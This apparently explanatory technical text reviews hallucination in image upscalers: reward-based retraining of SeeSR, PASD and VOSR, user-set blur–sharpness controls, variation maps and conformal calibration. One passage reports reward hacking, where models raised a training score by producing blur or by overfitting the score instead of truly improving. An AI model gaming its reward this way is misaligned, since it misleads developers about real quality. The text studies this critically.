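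Rocafort and colleagues added a reward to SeeSR's usual training on about 65,000 images. The reward came from a version of DINO that they had trained on people's yes-or-no judgements of whether a picture's meaning had changed. Ryou and colleagues retrained VOSR using VHA+, their fast predictor of the question-based VHA score, again with a MUSIQ term. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the scores before and after retraining. The rows use different test pictures.

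| Upscaler and fidelity measure | Fidelity | PSNR | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSR, rated by GPT-4o (higher is better) | 2.99, 3.85 | 23.68, 23.02 | 0.319, 0.255 | 68.7, 70.3 |
| PASD, rated by GPT-4o (higher is better) | 2.54, 3.74 | 23.55, 22.52 | 0.369, 0.264 | 65.5, 70.2 |
| SeeSR, predicted share of people who see a change (lower is better) | 0.434, 0.412 | 20.75, 21.08 | 0.399, 0.395 | – |
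| VOSR, VHA (lower is better) | 1.02, 0.95 | 23.77, 24.29 | 0.286, 0.282 | 70.0, 71.0 |

The gains in the first two rows are large. Both upscalers had worse hallucination scores than the regression network Swin2SR (3.38) before retraining and better scores afterwards. PSNR fell, meaning that the outputs matched the originals less closely pixel by pixel, although GPT-4o rated them more faithful in meaning.

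A model can score higher on a reward without improving in the way its developers intended. Ren and colleagues found this when they tested other rewards for SeeSR. A reward based on features from DINO's last layer gave the best hallucination score, 4.25, but MUSIQ fell sharply to 31.7, so the model had apparently avoided hallucination by producing blur. A reward that combined pixel accuracy with MUSIQ gave the highest MUSIQ score in that set of tests, 75.0, and the worst hallucination score, 1.61. PSNR had also risen, so a developer who looked only at PSNR and MUSIQ would have chosen that model.

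VOSR had a milder version of the same problem. After retraining, the VHA+ score on the RealSR photographs fell by 31 per cent, but VHA fell by only 7 per cent. On DRealSR the falls were 34 and 5 per cent. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to VHA+, the score used in training. The smaller improvement in VHA may still be real, and in one example the retrained model correctly drew an 8 that the old one had distorted.

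Rocafort and colleagues used DINO for the reward and three other vision networks to evaluate the results, which is better than scoring the model with its own reward. But they had trained all four networks on the same human ratings, so the other three may miss the same errors as DINO. The gain was also small, with the predicted share of people who would see a change in meaning falling by about two percentage points. In their examples, the retrained model correctly restored a bride that had previously come out as a rock and a rubber duck that had come out as a rubber parrot, but it still turned a flag into a lamp and restored faces poorly.

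The reward may not have caused even this gain. The researchers tried two strengths, 0.1 and 0.01, and the weaker one gave better results on every score. Ten more rounds of ordinary training might have helped by themselves, and a run with the reward set to zero would show whether they did.

All three groups support their retrained models with automatic scores and example pictures. GPT-4o's ratings are the strongest of this evidence because they weren't part of the reward. However, they agree only moderately with people's ratings of ordinary outputs, and the agreement could be weaker for a model trained to maximise a related score. A direct test would show people the original beside the outputs from before and after retraining, as Jin and colleagues did for their sampling method. The SeeSR and PASD models in the first two rows probably hallucinate less after retraining, but without such a test,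 a rise from 2.99 to 3.85 doesn't reliably show how much less.

### Letting the user choose between blurred and sharp

Some developers let the user set the balance between accuracy and realism. Zilberstein and colleagues do this by feeding the network one extra number, the lookahead, along with the picture. The lowest setting should give the best average guess, which is accurate but blurred, and the highest should give outputs that follow the distribution of real images.

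They proved that, for the simplest Gaussian images, the control follows the best possible tradeoff exactly. In the earlier example with one number and a reading of 1.2, turning up the control would move the output smoothly from 0.6 to 0.85. On photographs of animal faces with motion blur, moving the control from its lowest setting to its highest lowered PSNR from 25.4 to 23.3 and improved LPIPS from 0.347 to 0.207. The control worked less predictably near the top of its range when a square of the picture was missing. The network took about 10 days to train, compared with 4 for an ordinary network of its kind.

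In *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) use an existing diffusion model without retraining it. Such models add fresh random noise at each step, and the researchers multiply the variance of that noise by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the best average guess, while setting it to 1 gives a random draw from the possible originals. For the reading of 1.2, a λ of 0.25 would give random values centred on 0.6 with a variance of 0.125. Their average squared error would be 0.625, compared with 0.5 at λ = 0 and 1.0 at λ = 1. Wang and colleagues proved that this tradeoff is the best possible for each input when the possible originals follow a bell curve.

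At their sharpest setting, these tools add as much guessed detail as any other, but users can turn it down. Someone looking at a number plate could compare the sharpest and most blurred versions and distrust any stroke that appears only in the sharp one. A stroke that also appears in the blurred one has better support, but it could still be wrong if the prior is wrong.

### Several answers and maps of uncertainty

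Running a diffusion upscaler several times on the same picture is an easy way to look for invented detail. If six of ten runs show an 8 on a number plate and four show a 3, neither digit is reliable. Software can map these differences by computing how much each pixel's value varies across the runs.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If all ten runs show a 3, the input may have determined the digit, or the model may be biased towards 3s. A map of variation between runs would probably have given little warning about the network that kept turning a handwritten 4 into a 9.

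Variation between runs can also be harmless. If the runs place the edge of a roof one pixel apart, the map shows a bright line of uncertainty there, even though the edge is real. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) reduces this problem by computing the variation over small neighbourhoods and then blurring the map.

### Calibrating the map

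A map of this kind doesn't show how much variation is too much. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, sets the cut-off using pictures whose originals are available. Earlier methods mostly gave a range for each pixel, such as a brightness between 40 and 180, which is hard for a viewer to use. Adame and colleagues instead divide the picture into trusted and untrusted areas:

1. Collect good pictures that the upscaler did not see in training, shrink them and upscale them again.
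2. For each picture, compute the uncertainty map and the actual error at every pixel.
3. For each possible cut-off, trust only the pixels whose uncertainty is at or below it, and record the worst error among the trusted pixels in each picture.
4. Choose the highest cut-off that satisfies the rule below.
5. In a new picture, mark every pixel above the cut-off as untrusted.

The rule is

(sum of the worst errors + largest possible error) / (n + 1) ≤ α

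where n is the number of calibration pictures and α is the average worst error that the user will accept. Suppose that errors run from 0 to 1, that there are nine calibration pictures, and that α is 0.2.

| Cut-off | Sum of the nine worst errors | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | (0.4 + 1) / 10 = 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.9 + 1) / 10 = 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | (1.6 + 1) / 10 = 0.26 |

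Of these three cut-offs, 0.2 is the highest that satisfies the rule. In a new picture, the software would treat a pixel with an uncertainty of 0.15 as reliable and mark one with 0.25. The added 1 accounts for the new picture by assuming it has the largest possible error. With only nine pictures, α cannot be lower than 0.1, but with 999 it can be as low as 0.001.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, the guarantee is that its worst error in the trusted area will be at most α on average. Individual pictures can still exceed α. At a cut-off of 0.2, for example, the worst errors in nine pictures could be 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so one picture exceeds the limit even though the average is well below it. The owner of a particular photograph can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions. The guarantee also doesn't cover other kinds of picture,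 so if the cut-off was calibrated on sharp landscapes and buildings, it doesn't apply to a compressed frame from a security camera.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on how the user measures error. In one version, Adame and colleagues have people mark where the calibration outputs visibly differ from the originals. The error at each pixel is then 0 or 1, so the average worst error is the share of pictures with at least one marked difference in the trusted area. In their main examples α was 0.187, which allows such a difference in almost one picture in five.

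Adame and colleagues tested the method with SinSR, a diffusion upscaler, on 2,000 high-resolution photographs. The measured error stayed just below the chosen limit, as the theory predicts. But when the measure was based on people's markings, the software marked large areas of the example images as untrusted. The researchers note that all of these areas did differ from the original in colour, texture or lighting. That is a fair defence of the method, but viewers may see little point in enlarging a picture if most of the result is unreliable.

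They got much smaller untrusted areas by blurring both pictures before measuring the error, in some cases with a blur 64 pixels wide. This weakens the guarantee considerably. If the upscaler has enlarged a picture by four in each direction, 64 pixels in the output correspond to 16 in the input, so the comparison is coarser than the picture the user started with. Such a blur would almost erase a wrong digit on a distant number plate. The researchers reject blurring the outputs before computing the uncertainty map because it undoes the upscaling, and the same objection applies here.

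It can be hard to find calibration pictures that a large model has never seen, but Adame and colleagues proved a limit on how much reusing training pictures weakens the guarantee. If 20 of 100 calibration pictures were in the training data, the guaranteed average rises from α to α × 101/81, or about 1.25α. Their method also works with models available only through an online service, provided the service doesn't change the model after calibration. Unlike the provenance labels on phone photographs, the resulting map shows which parts of the picture to doubt.

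*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) describes a related method for CT scans. It constructs a set of images that are statistically plausible given a scan's measurements, and classes any reconstruction outside the set as a hallucination. In its tests, reconstructions inside the set were closer to the true image than those outside, as measured by PSNR. This check is more practical for a hospital than the FDA scientists' patch test, which needs a reference scan. But the main theorem doesn't guarantee how often the method will catch a hallucination, and a false structure that fits the measurements could well remain inside the set.
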